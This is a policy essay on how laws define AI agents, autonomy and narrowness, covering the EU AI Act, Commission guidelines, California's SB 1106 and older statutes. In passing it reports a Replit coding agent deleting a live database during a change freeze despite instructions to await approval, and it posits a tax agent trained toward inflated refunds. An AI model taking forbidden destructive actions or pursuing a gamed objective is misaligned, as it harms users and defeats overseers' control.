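# Defining and verifying agency, narrowness and autonomy as legal categories for AI

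## Why would a law sort AI systems by agency, autonomy or narrowness?

Lawmakers and researchers who want different rules for different artificial intelligence (AI) systems often propose sorting the systems by how they act. Agency here means pursuing a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person choosing or approving each step, and narrowness means being limited to one task or a small set of tasks. The European Union's AI Act includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed tiers of regulation that are stricter for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued for a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it.

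The main reason to sort AI systems this way is that they differ in when a person can step in. If a chatbot gives wrong tax advice, the taxpayer reads it before anything happens to her return, but if a program files the return itself, the mistake reaches the tax office before she sees it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the general finding that failures of AI agents carry distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, add that a single standard for every agent would create needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in the oversight of others.

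A law might sort AI systems by narrowness for a different reason. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, compares the step from narrow to general systems with the step from a calculator to a computer. The wider the range of possible outputs, the harder it is for a developer to predict what customers will do with the product, and the more parties affect how it performs.

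### Model, system, scaffold, agent

A language model that answers questions about income tax, for example, is a trained network, which consists of a large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) and an architecture for computing with them. It takes in text, returns text and does nothing between calls. To offer it to the public, a company needs at least a web page where people can type, and usually a standing instruction to keep to tax matters, a searchable copy of the tax code and a filter for bad answers. The model and these additions together form an AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, makes the same distinction. It defines the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and treats the interface, the standing instruction and the searchable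 documents as parts of the system.

Now the company lets the product file returns, which it can do without changing the model's weights. A programmer writes ordinary code, called a scaffold, that gives the model a list of available operations (open the client's bank statements, fill in a field, submit the form), checks the model's output for a request to use one, carries out the request and feeds the result back in as new input. Reid and colleagues describe the resulting cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat, and they count a system as an AI agent only if it has such a loop. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the system is running. A tax program that always runs the same five steps, with a language model drafting the cover letter at step four, is therefore not an agent.

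Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the code that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and memory around it. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the two words interchangeably for every fixed part of an agent other than the weights. This broader sense is enough for legal purposes, because a customer can write either kind of code without retraining the model.

The two tax products contain the same model, so an inspector who looked only at the model would have no basis for classifying them differently. They differ in their scaffolds. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent by its model parameters and its scaffold, which jointly determine its behaviour. Sun and colleagues make a similar point in criticising the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose definitions many AI laws copy), which in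 2022 wrote of models that interact with their environment. A game-playing model outputs probabilities over moves, and the surrounding software makes the move, so the capacity to act lies in the system. The inspector also could not safely predict how the filing product will behave by questioning the model without its scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls that inference a strong and unsubstantiated assumption, because a model inside a scaffold receives a far larger and more complex stream of inputs, and its outputs, interactions and internal processing may differ too.

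Agency does not come only from the scaffold, though. Reid and colleagues point out that a loop around a model is necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, and that developers now train models specifically to make multi-step plans and use tools. Some of what makes the filing product work was already in the model's weights when it only answered questions.

### Properties that come apart

Agency, autonomy and generality vary separately, as five familiar kinds of system show. Public discussion tends to treat them as a single scale, from the narrow passive tool to the general autonomous agent.

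| System | Goal pursued through action | Human approval of each step | Range of tasks | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely: one fixed response to temperature | None | One | A boiler |
| Auction bidding bot | Yes: win the item below a price cap | None during the auction | One | Its owner's money |
| Game-playing program | Yes, with long plans | None during a game | One game | A board |
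| General chatbot | Little: one reply per question | A person decides what to do with each reply | Very wide | Nothing directly |
| Coding agent | Yes, over many steps | Depends on the settings | Wide | Files, servers, whatever its tools reach |

Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions from computer science. Under the one in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, an agent need only perceive its environment and act on it, so a thermostat qualifies. Shavit and colleagues (2023) require actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. A thermostat does not qualify under this definition because its manufacturer specified its one response.

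The game-playing program is a much clearer case of goal-directedness, the degree to which one can explain or predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues an objective. One can predict a chess engine's moves rather well by supposing that it is trying to win. The engine is also extremely narrow. Reid and colleagues list chess engines and self-driving cars among the narrower systems that have agentic loops, so certifying that a system is narrow would not be evidence that it is passive. The general chatbot, by contrast, is extremely broad but takes no actions of its own.

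A bidding bot and a chess engine look alike on agency, autonomy and narrowness, but only the bot can empty a bank account. They differ in their affordances, the actions open to a system in its setting. A statute that sorted systems by autonomy alone would treat the two the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel account for this difference with a separate dimension, efficacy, alongside autonomy, goal complexity and generality.

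The coding agent's autonomy depends partly on its configuration. The scaffold may contain checkpoints at which a person approves the next command, and a customer may be able to switch them off. Doing so makes the product more autonomous without changing the model. Any law that classifies systems by autonomy therefore has to specify when to measure a system and whose configuration to measure.

### The parts of a legal category

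A category in a statute has a trigger, the facts that bring a system within it, and a consequence, the duties or exemptions that follow. Someone has to classify the system, and if the parties disagree, someone has to carry the burden of proof.

Suppose a statute requires the provider of an "AI agent" to register it, keep logs and maintain a way to stop it, but exempts "assistive systems". A system might count as an agent if it can submit a legally binding document without a person's approval. The tax company could classify its own product, a regulator could classify it before release, or a court could decide after something has gone wrong. The courts' role has grown in the United States. Cavello and colleagues explain that Congress used to leave much of the interpretation of technical terms to executive agencies, but the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened the agencies'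 authority to interpret them, so more now depends on the statute's wording.

The burden of proof may decide more cases than the definition does, because the company has the scaffold's source code and the logs, while the regulator sees only a website. Missing evidence helps the company if the regulator must prove that the product is an agent, but hurts it if the company must prove that the product is merely assistive.

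A law must also specify whom the duty binds. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides a regulation's scope into what it covers (material scope), whom it covers (personal), where it applies (territorial) and when (temporal). The tax product may involve one firm that trained the model, another that wrote the scaffold and an accountant who turned the approvals off. In a case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault on them rather than on the maker of the underlying model because it found that components they had added at the system level had elicited the output.

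### Why a favoured category needs a firmer edge

The invented statute imposes lighter duties on "assistive systems", so developers have a reason to claim that label. A researcher who loosely calls a thermostat an agent does little harm, since nobody redesigns thermostats in response. But once an exemption depends on a word, borderline cases no longer occur at random, because companies just outside the boundary will look for the cheapest way to qualify.

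The easiest way to avoid a legal category may leave the risk unchanged. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025), a survey of one hundred legal and policy definitions, suggests that a developer faced with a clear autonomy requirement could have the system issue a recommendation so confidently that the average user rubber-stamps it. In the tax case, the product would complete the whole return and show a large "Submit" button, and users would approve every filing without reading it.

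Some responses to the incentive are welcome. A company that removes the filing function to escape registration has done roughly what the legislature hoped for, because it gave up the feature that created the danger. A favoured category is poorly defined if a developer can qualify for it while keeping that feature.

If the definition of "assistive system" is too broad, the strict rules for agents cover too few systems, even if the definition of an agent is flawless. How much that matters depends on the field. Weitzel would accept rules that cover too many systems for autonomous weapons, where the worst outcome is a developer designing a system to avoid the law, and rules that cover too few for telemarketing, where a few extra calls do less harm than burdening every maker of mobile apps.

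### Schuett's requirements for a legal definition

Schuett listed the requirements a definition must meet to set the scope of an AI regulation, and traced each one to European or American law or to good legislative practice.

- The definition must not be over-inclusive, that is, catch cases that need no regulation given the law's objective. This follows from the principle of proportionality. Russell and Norvig's sense of "agent", which takes in thermostats, would fail.
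- It must not be under-inclusive and miss cases that do need regulation, or the law will not be effective. A definition limited to software that presses "Submit" by itself has this fault.
- It must be precise enough to settle clearly whether a particular case falls within it. In the EU the requirement comes from the principle of legal certainty, and in the US from the vagueness doctrine, under which a statute is defective if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning.
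- It must be understandable, which means staying near the ordinary use of words so that people without expert knowledge can, at least in principle, apply it. The legal sources are the same as for precision.
- It should be practicable: those who apply it should be able to decide a case with little effort, from information they typically have.
- It should be flexible, with no element that is likely to change in the foreseeable future.

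Schuett finds existing definitions of "AI" over-inclusive, imprecise and, in some cases, also under-inclusive. Flexibility is the only requirement on this list that they clearly meet. He recommends that lawmakers drop the term from the scope of their rules and instead name the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that create risk. He admits that the scoring is subjective and that the list covers only EU and US law and is probably incomplete. Sun and colleagues add that each element of a definition should correspond to something observable or documentable, so that a regulator can verify compliance objectively.

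Agency and autonomy are closest to what Schuett calls capabilities, and one of his examples is the ability to make decisions without human involvement. He rates capability definitions as precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, but poor at picking out the right cases. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both manipulate physical objects. Similarly, one virtual assistant might remind its owner of birthdays while another buys things, and only the second calls for consumer protection. He proposes combining elements in a definition, such as a capability and an application.

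Schuett's high mark for precision looks too generous for autonomy. Schuett gives it because many capabilities are binary, in that a machine either can move objects or cannot, but autonomy comes in degrees. Weitzel found autonomy or decision-making in 54% of the definitions he surveyed, usually with no stated minimum, and he argues that nearly all programs have some autonomy. For example, when a user asks for a full-screen picture of a dog, the computer sets over two million pixels without instruction. He suggests requiring "substantial" autonomy, which is still vague, or naming the decision at issue, such as autonomy over dismissing an employee. For the tax product, the second option would give "autonomy over submitting a return", which an official could check far more easily.

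### Rules, standards and vehicles in the park

A legislature can write that test as a rule, which settles most of the content before anyone acts, or as a standard, which leaves much of it to whoever judges the case afterwards. "No system may submit a return unless a person has confirmed it" is a rule. Replacing the condition with "without meaningful human oversight" would make it a standard.

The classic discussion of how far a rule's wording can settle cases in advance began with a 1958 article by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids an automobile, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. He called this indeterminacy at the edges of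 rules their "open texture", and he considered it an advantage because it leaves room to deal sensibly with cases that nobody foresaw. A program that files returns overnight, unattended, is in the core of "AI agent", while the product with the large "Submit" button is in the penumbra.

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, disputed the idea that a rule has a core of cases where its wording alone settles whether it applies. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, retells his counterexample: a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Chess engines raise the same problem for AI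 law, because they are agents by most definitions but harmless when they play chess. The rubber-stamped tax return poses the converse problem, because the rule's wording allows something that its purpose would rule out.

According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Schauer agrees with Hart that rules often have a core that people can apply without looking behind the words. Legal systems may differ, however, in how firmly officials then hold to those words. Schauer's later paper, *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011), rejects the claim that law by its nature has an open texture beyond that of the language in which its rules are written. If he is right, a legislature that wants its definition of an agent applied literally can reasonably hope for that in some courts but not in others.

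The conditions in which people decide also seem to affect how they read a rule. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, found that moral purposes influenced participants' readings when conditions favoured spontaneous judgement, and that participants kept closer to the text when conditions favoured analysis. If officials behave like the participants, a hurried inspector and a deliberating court could put the same tax product in different categories.

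Both a rule and a standard have drawbacks when the law favours a category. A rule gives an honest company certainty, but a less honest one can use it to work out what button to add to qualify. A standard can rule out the button, but a cautious developer will not know how much oversight is "meaningful". Weitzel also observes that vague wording may attract risk-seeking developers who think they can game it.

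## What do current laws mean by autonomy and by an AI agent?

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an "AI system" partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" but sets no test for how much autonomy is enough, which makes autonomy a standard rather than a rule. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains the term briefly, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain it in more detail. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, but a company that wants to know whether the Act covers its product will probably start with them.

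The Commission splits the definition into seven elements. One of its examples of an AI system is a spam filter trained on emails people had labelled "spam" or "not spam". The table compares this filter with a coding agent.

| Element of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading | Spam filter | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | Yes | Yes |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Some independence from human involvement | Sorts each message by itself | Chooses and runs commands |
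| Adaptiveness after deployment | Optional, because the text has "may" | Not needed | Not needed |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals that the developer encoded, or that one can deduce from behaviour | Label messages correctly | Complete the programming task |
| Inference | Learns from data, or reasons from knowledge that experts encoded | Learned from labelled emails | Contains a trained language model |
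| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | A label | Code and commands |
| Influence on an environment | Affects physical objects, data or software | Changes what reaches the inbox | Changes files and servers |

Both systems qualify. A system does not have to show every element throughout its life, so the spam filter would still qualify if it learned only while the developer was building it.

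### Autonomy as a minimum condition

The Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" sets a minimum condition and does not mean that the Act treats systems differently according to how autonomous they are. Recital 12 explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission concludes that this rules out only systems designed to run entirely under manual control. Under paragraph 18 of the guidelines, a system that needs a person to supply its input still qualifies, provided that nobody controls its output by hand or specifies it exactly.

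The tax company's chatbot therefore meets the autonomy element as easily as the version that files returns overnight, and switching the approval steps on or off makes no difference. A pocket calculator might meet it too, since the user enters the numbers and nobody dictates the answer. The calculator stays outside the Act because it follows rules that people wrote out in full, and so lacks the inference element, which the Commission calls indispensable. The Commission describes autonomy and inference as going "hand in hand", and it is hard to think of a product that would meet the inference element but not the autonomy element.

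The last element causes a similar difficulty for a lighter tier for passive systems. The Commission reads the words about influencing an environment as emphasising that AI systems "are not passive". On that reading, if a legislature copied the European definition and then exempted passive AI systems, the exemption would not apply to any system.

The degree of autonomy affects how a company complies with the Act, but not whether the Act covers its product. The Commission calls it an important consideration for providers when they design human oversight and other safeguards.

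California's definition of AI, in effect since January 2025, has an even weaker condition. It covers a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and it does not require any independence from people. *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on agentic AI by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces most of this wording to the OECD's 2023 definition.

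### The exclusions

If autonomy excludes almost nothing, the Act's scope depends on whether a system performs inference. Recital 12 excludes "simpler traditional software" and systems that run only on rules written by people. The European Commission's guidelines sort these excluded systems into four groups (paragraphs 40 to 51).

- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions and involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are a database query for last month's customers and an ordinary spreadsheet.
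- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation may use machine learning, but only to speed up or approximate an established method. One example predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate its bandwidth.
- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb that a programmer wrote to find a good enough answer quickly.
- Simple prediction systems perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

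The exclusion for basic data processing is fairly easy to apply. If the tax company sold a form that only added up the figures, an official could read the code and see that none of it was learned from data.

The exclusion for simple prediction is harder to apply because it depends on performance. Read literally, it would exclude an elaborate neural network that forecast a shop's sales no better than an average would, while a more accurate network would fall under the Act. A company would have to make this comparison before it knew whether the Act applied.

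The Commission accepts that systems covered by the optimisation exclusion can infer, but holds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. It suggests that one indication of this could be that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years", and it names linear and logistic regression among the well-established methods. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs, and lenders have long used it to predict whether a borrower will repay. The Act lists judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but a lender could argue that the Act does not apply to its scoring at all because its method has been in use for many years.

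A regulator could reply that the paragraph concerns systems that improve optimisation, and that scoring borrowers is a different task. The regulator could add that the Commission lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI, and a bank can build that with logistic regression too. Still, the age of a technique is poor evidence of how much harm it can do. Age also does not separate the Commission's own examples, since the Commission counts trained spam filters as AI and they have been around since the 1990s.

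Paragraphs 39 and 48 are also difficult to reconcile. Paragraph 39 lists expert systems and "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system, but paragraph 48 excludes classical heuristics. Its example is a chess program that uses minimax, a search method that looks ahead through possible moves and assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply. The program therefore seems to qualify as an AI system under paragraph 39, even though paragraph 48 excludes it.

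The chess example also shows that the definition has little to do with agency. A minimax program pursues a goal through long sequences of moves without anyone approving them, yet on the Commission's reading it is not an AI system. A chess engine that learned by playing against itself would be one, although it pursues the same goal in the same way. The spam filter, which pursues no goal in the ordinary sense, also counts as an AI system. The classification of these programs depends on how the developer built them, which matters little to someone who wants stricter rules for agents.

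Recital 12 supports this looseness by calling for flexibility to keep up with rapid technical change. The Commission accordingly declines to give an exhaustive list and asks for a case-by-case rather than mechanical assessment. It also points out that the "vast majority" of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, because the prohibitions, the high-risk duties and the transparency rules each have their own conditions. This is a good answer to the complaint that the definition is too broad, since a harmless program included by mistake will usually face no duties. It does not resolve the problem with the exclusions, because a system outside Article 3(1) also escapes the high-risk rules, however it is used.

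### Objectives and intended purpose

Article 3(1) refers to a system's objectives, but whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends mainly on its intended purpose, which may differ from its objectives (recital 12). The Commission describes objectives as internal to the system. A developer may encode one explicitly, for example as a quantity for the system to maximise. Others are implicit and can only be deduced from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as set out in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. In the Commission's example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and the intended purpose of helping one department with certain tasks.

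The tax product's objective could differ from its intended purpose. Suppose test users gave higher ratings to larger refunds, and training on those ratings led the product to make refunds as large as possible. That implicit objective would appear nowhere in the manual, where the intended purpose would still be to prepare accurate returns. An inspector could read the intended purpose quickly, but to find the objective she would have to study what the product does with many different clients.

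The Act's word "objectives" is also much broader than goal-directedness. The spam filter has an objective because its developer trained it to mislabel fewer emails. The definition does not require a system to pursue an objective over several steps or to choose actions to reach it.

### An Act that does not define agents

The AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call this a "deliberate design choice" in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They say the legislature chose to regulate AI systems rather than particular architectures so that it would not have to update the definition each time developers found a new way to build them. They find that an AI agent meets every element of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), and that the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers everything from an agent that asks before each action to one that never asks.

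The neutrality was deliberate, but the legislature did not necessarily have today's agents in mind. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and Gardhouse and her co-authors note that it became law before agents were widely used.

Nannini and colleagues also give a practical reason for leaving the term out. Most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, so a regulator can learn little about the risk from the design. They argue that the risk depends on the field in which the agent works, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk under the Act because recruitment is one of the listed high-risk uses. An agent that writes and deploys code mostly faces transparency duties, plus the EU's cybersecurity rules if the code goes into products. They therefore advise providers to begin by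 listing everything their agent can do, the data it handles and the people it affects, and not to spend time on whether it counts as an agent.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but they think it fits agents badly. They say the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided between parties with distinct roles, such as the company that provides the system and the one that uses it. An agent that picks its own tools and changes its plans as it goes challenges all three assumptions.

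Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and had lost money by the end of the month. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. No single output explains these trivial losses, which built up over many small decisions, partly because people learned how to exploit the agent. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that measures of accuracy and robustness are a poor guide to whether an agent will carry out a long task reliably. Those requirements would not have applied to the vending machine anyway, because running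 a shop is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nannini and colleagues mainly ask which systems the Act covers, and a separate definition of agents would add little there. Gardhouse and colleagues ask whether the duties work once they apply, and Nannini and colleagues are not optimistic about that either. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace, and they report that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Adding the word "agent" to Article 3 would not solve the problems that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, because those concern how and when regulators examine a system.

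### Human involvement and the high-risk class

One route into the Act's high-risk category is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, base this classification only on whether a system's intended purpose includes a listed use. Human involvement "has no effect" on the class, because a human reviewer does not change what the system is for. Ranking job applicants is thus a high-risk use even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

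This position makes sense because Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight also took a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could escape all the duties that apply to that class by fulfilling one of them.

Supervision has a small role in an exemption from the high-risk class. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that does not profile people by showing that it meets one of four conditions. The way people work with the system can help to show that it performs only a narrow procedural task, only prepares for someone else's assessment, or improves work that a person has already finished. A program that corrects the grammar in a teacher's completed evaluation might qualify for the last reason. The Commission adds that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to be involved.

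Under the draft, a developer would therefore gain nothing by adding a confirmation step, the rubber-stamp trick that Weitzel describes. But the same approach leaves a gap for anyone who thinks a system deserves stricter rules because it acts alone. Preparing a private client's tax return does not appear to be a listed use, so Annex III would cover neither the version that waits for a click nor the version that files unattended.

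Two further rules in the European Commission's draft limit a provider's ability to avoid high-risk classification through how it describes or designs a system. A system presented as suitable for almost any use counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses. Linked components, including agentic ones, count as a single system if they together serve a high-risk purpose.

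The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission missed its original deadline of 2 February 2026 (IAPP, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that a consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. As of October 2026, no final version appears to exist. The final guidelines will not be binding, and the rules they interpret do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

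### Texts that name agents

American federal law has defined a kind of software agent since 2000. The E-SIGN Act, which gives electronic signatures and contracts the same standing as paper ones, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records, without "review or action by an individual" at the time. The program doesn't need goals or the ability to plan, so an online shop's software that automatically confirms orders qualifies.

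The legal consequence is also modest. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person whom the contract would bind. The label brings no safety duties, so a company has no reason to avoid it and may even want it, because it helps make automated contracts enforceable. Congress could therefore use a very broad definition without worrying much about evasion. The test is also fairly practical, because it concerns one action at one moment. Records can often show whether somebody reviewed an order before the software accepted it.

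More recent official texts describe agents by what they can do. According to Nannini and colleagues, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, describes agentic AI as systems that act with limited human interaction to fulfil goals rather than isolated tasks, and that can reason, plan and coordinate their actions.

The OECD's February 2026 paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, draws on academic definitions to distinguish an "AI agent" from "agentic AI". As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs. Agentic AI generally refers to several coordinated agents that break down tasks and pursue complex objectives over extended periods with minimal supervision.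 Some people treat the terms as synonyms, but by this usage a single coding agent is an AI agent and usually not agentic AI. A statute that adopted the term "agentic AI" with the OECD's explanation could miss most of the products it was meant to cover.

### California's SB 1106

California's Senate Bill 1106, a failed attempt to put AI agents into statute, began as a bill about data brokers. The Senate passed that version by 39 votes to 0 on 19 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026). Senator Christopher Cabaldon then replaced his bill's contents in the Assembly with a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit organisation, told the Assembly committee that the bill would be the first American law to define the term.

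The version of 11 June covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose outputs depend partly on chance, and it required three capabilities at once. The system had to:

- optimise toward multistep or abstract objectives by dynamically breaking down or delegating tasks;
- carry out actions, such as running code, using external tools, making purchases or entering accounts that require a login;
- reach outside its own or the user's network or shell (a shell is a program through which one gives commands to a computer).

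The Center objected to each part. Some agents are not stochastic, and an enforcement agency would have to prove how stochastic a system was before any duty applied. Requiring all three capabilities would exempt a system that carried out tasks and used outside services by itself but did not leave its network. The detailed technical criteria would also become outdated quickly. The first objection is especially strong because randomness is often a setting the developer can change. A developer can have a language model always choose the most probable next word. This removes most of the randomness, but the agent can still do nearly everything it did before.

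The committee's staff agreed that the definition was "neither simple nor broad", and they thought it should be both. It should be simple so that businesses and courts can tell whether a law covers a product without analysing its technical design. Breadth matters because later laws borrow earlier definitions, and a legislature can narrow a broad term for one purpose more easily than it can widen a narrow one. California's 2024 definition of AI, for example, had spread to 13 sections of the state's codes within eighteen months. The staff's alternative wording was simple, but it defined agentic AI as a system "composed of one or more agents", which leaves open what an agent is. The Center's proposal was also circular, and it might not have covered an agent working alone because it required "multiple coordinated AI agents".

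In July the committee adopted a replacement definition from Cabaldon. It covers an AI system that can take on an abstract or multi-step goal, divide up or delegate the work by itself, and adjust its behaviour to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". The system must also be able to act in the world. The definition now lists running code, making purchases and logging into accounts as examples, and no longer includes the word "stochastic". The drafting was hasty, and the list of examples ends with "operating outside its own", without the noun that should follow.

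The July replacement is broader than the June original in most respects, but narrower in one that bears directly on autonomy. It requires the system to act on results instead of the user's consent, whereas the original said only that the system's behaviour "may include" this. The new text leaves unclear whether the tax product with the large "Submit" button is agentic. Its maker could now argue that it is not, because it waits for consent. A regulator could answer that it waits only at the end, after choosing and revising dozens of steps on its own.

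It also leaves open what waiting means. The committee's staff describe a 2025 incident in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database, with data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on changes. The agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval, so according to its instructions it was an agent that waited for consent. The word "can" in the July text may be enough to cover it, but a definition would be safer if it distinguished between telling a system to wait and making it unable to continue.

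Both versions excluded systems that respond only to direct prompts and lack access to a network or shell. A chatbot that can search the web does not fit this exclusion because it has network access, but it would be agentic only if it also met the main definition.

The bill would have required little. One state office would have had to consider agentic AI when it analysed threats to critical infrastructure, and another would have had to list the agentic systems that state agencies use. The bill placed no duties on developers and nobody registered opposition, but it still failed. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, records that the Assembly's Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August, and the legislative session ended on 31 August.

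California's Government Code treats human review differently. It defines an "automated decision system" as one that serves "to assist or replace" human discretionary decisions and materially affects people. Because assisting is enough, a system still qualifies when a person makes the final decision. The definition also excludes spam filters, firewalls and calculators by name, which is cruder than the Commission's discussion of inference but far easier to apply.

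Human review is again decisive under a newer California law. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The bill proposed to stop employers from relying solely on automated decision systems to discipline or dismiss workers. It regulates the employer's conduct, so an official would ask how a particular dismissal was decided and would not have to classify the software as autonomous.

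### The wordings compared

The texts that define agents or AI systems differ in all four of the elements that people usually associate with agency.

| Text and term | Goals | Planning | Tools and actions | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "AI system" | Explicit or implicit objectives | Not required | Outputs that can influence an environment | Some independence from it |
| E-SIGN Act, "electronic agent" | Not required | Not required | Initiates actions or responds to records | No review or action at the time |
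| European Data Protection Supervisor, agentic AI | Goals rather than isolated tasks | Reasons and plans | Coordinates actions in changing environments | Limited |
| OECD, "AI agent" | Specific goals | Not mentioned, but adapts to new inputs | Uses tools as needed | A degree of autonomy |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | Complex objectives over long periods | Several agents break down tasks | Acts in open-ended environments | Minimal supervision |
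| SB 1106, June version | Multistep or abstract objectives | Breaks down or delegates tasks | Acts, and reaches outside its network or shell | May act on results instead of consent |
| SB 1106, July version | Multistep or abstract goals | Breaks down or delegates tasks independently | Acts in the world, with tools as one example | Adjusts without waiting for consent |

The tax product with its "Submit" button is classified differently under different rows of the table. It is an AI system under the AI Act, and very probably an AI agent under the OECD's definition, since it uses tools to reach a goal with some autonomy. Under the E-SIGN Act, the submission is probably not the work of an electronic agent, because a person acts at that moment, even if she has read nothing. If the company removed the button, the E-SIGN classification would change and the July version of SB 1106 would clearly apply,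 but the product would still be an AI system under the AI Act.

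## How have similar definitions fared in older laws?

Lawmakers tried to distinguish automatic systems from human-controlled ones well before anyone sold AI agents. A US telemarketing law, the EU's data protection regulation and a New York City law on hiring software have each led to years of argument about where automation begins. The levels of driving automation that carmakers assign to their own products have led to the same argument.

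The underlying choice in these arguments is whether a law classifies a system by what its maker intends, what it does now, or what somebody could make it do. The invented tax product could be classified differently under each test. Its maker may sell it as an assistant that drafts returns, while an accountant has switched off the approvals so that it files them. Anyone with a programmer could also give the plain chatbot the ability to file returns.

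### Autodialers and the word "capacity"

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991 to curb abusive telemarketing. The Act restricts calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, unless the person called has consented. It defines an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. A random generator could ring an emergency line, and a sequential one, which counts upwards, could tie up every line in an office with consecutive numbers.

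A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully, so a company that sends a million texts has a strong reason to stay outside the definition.

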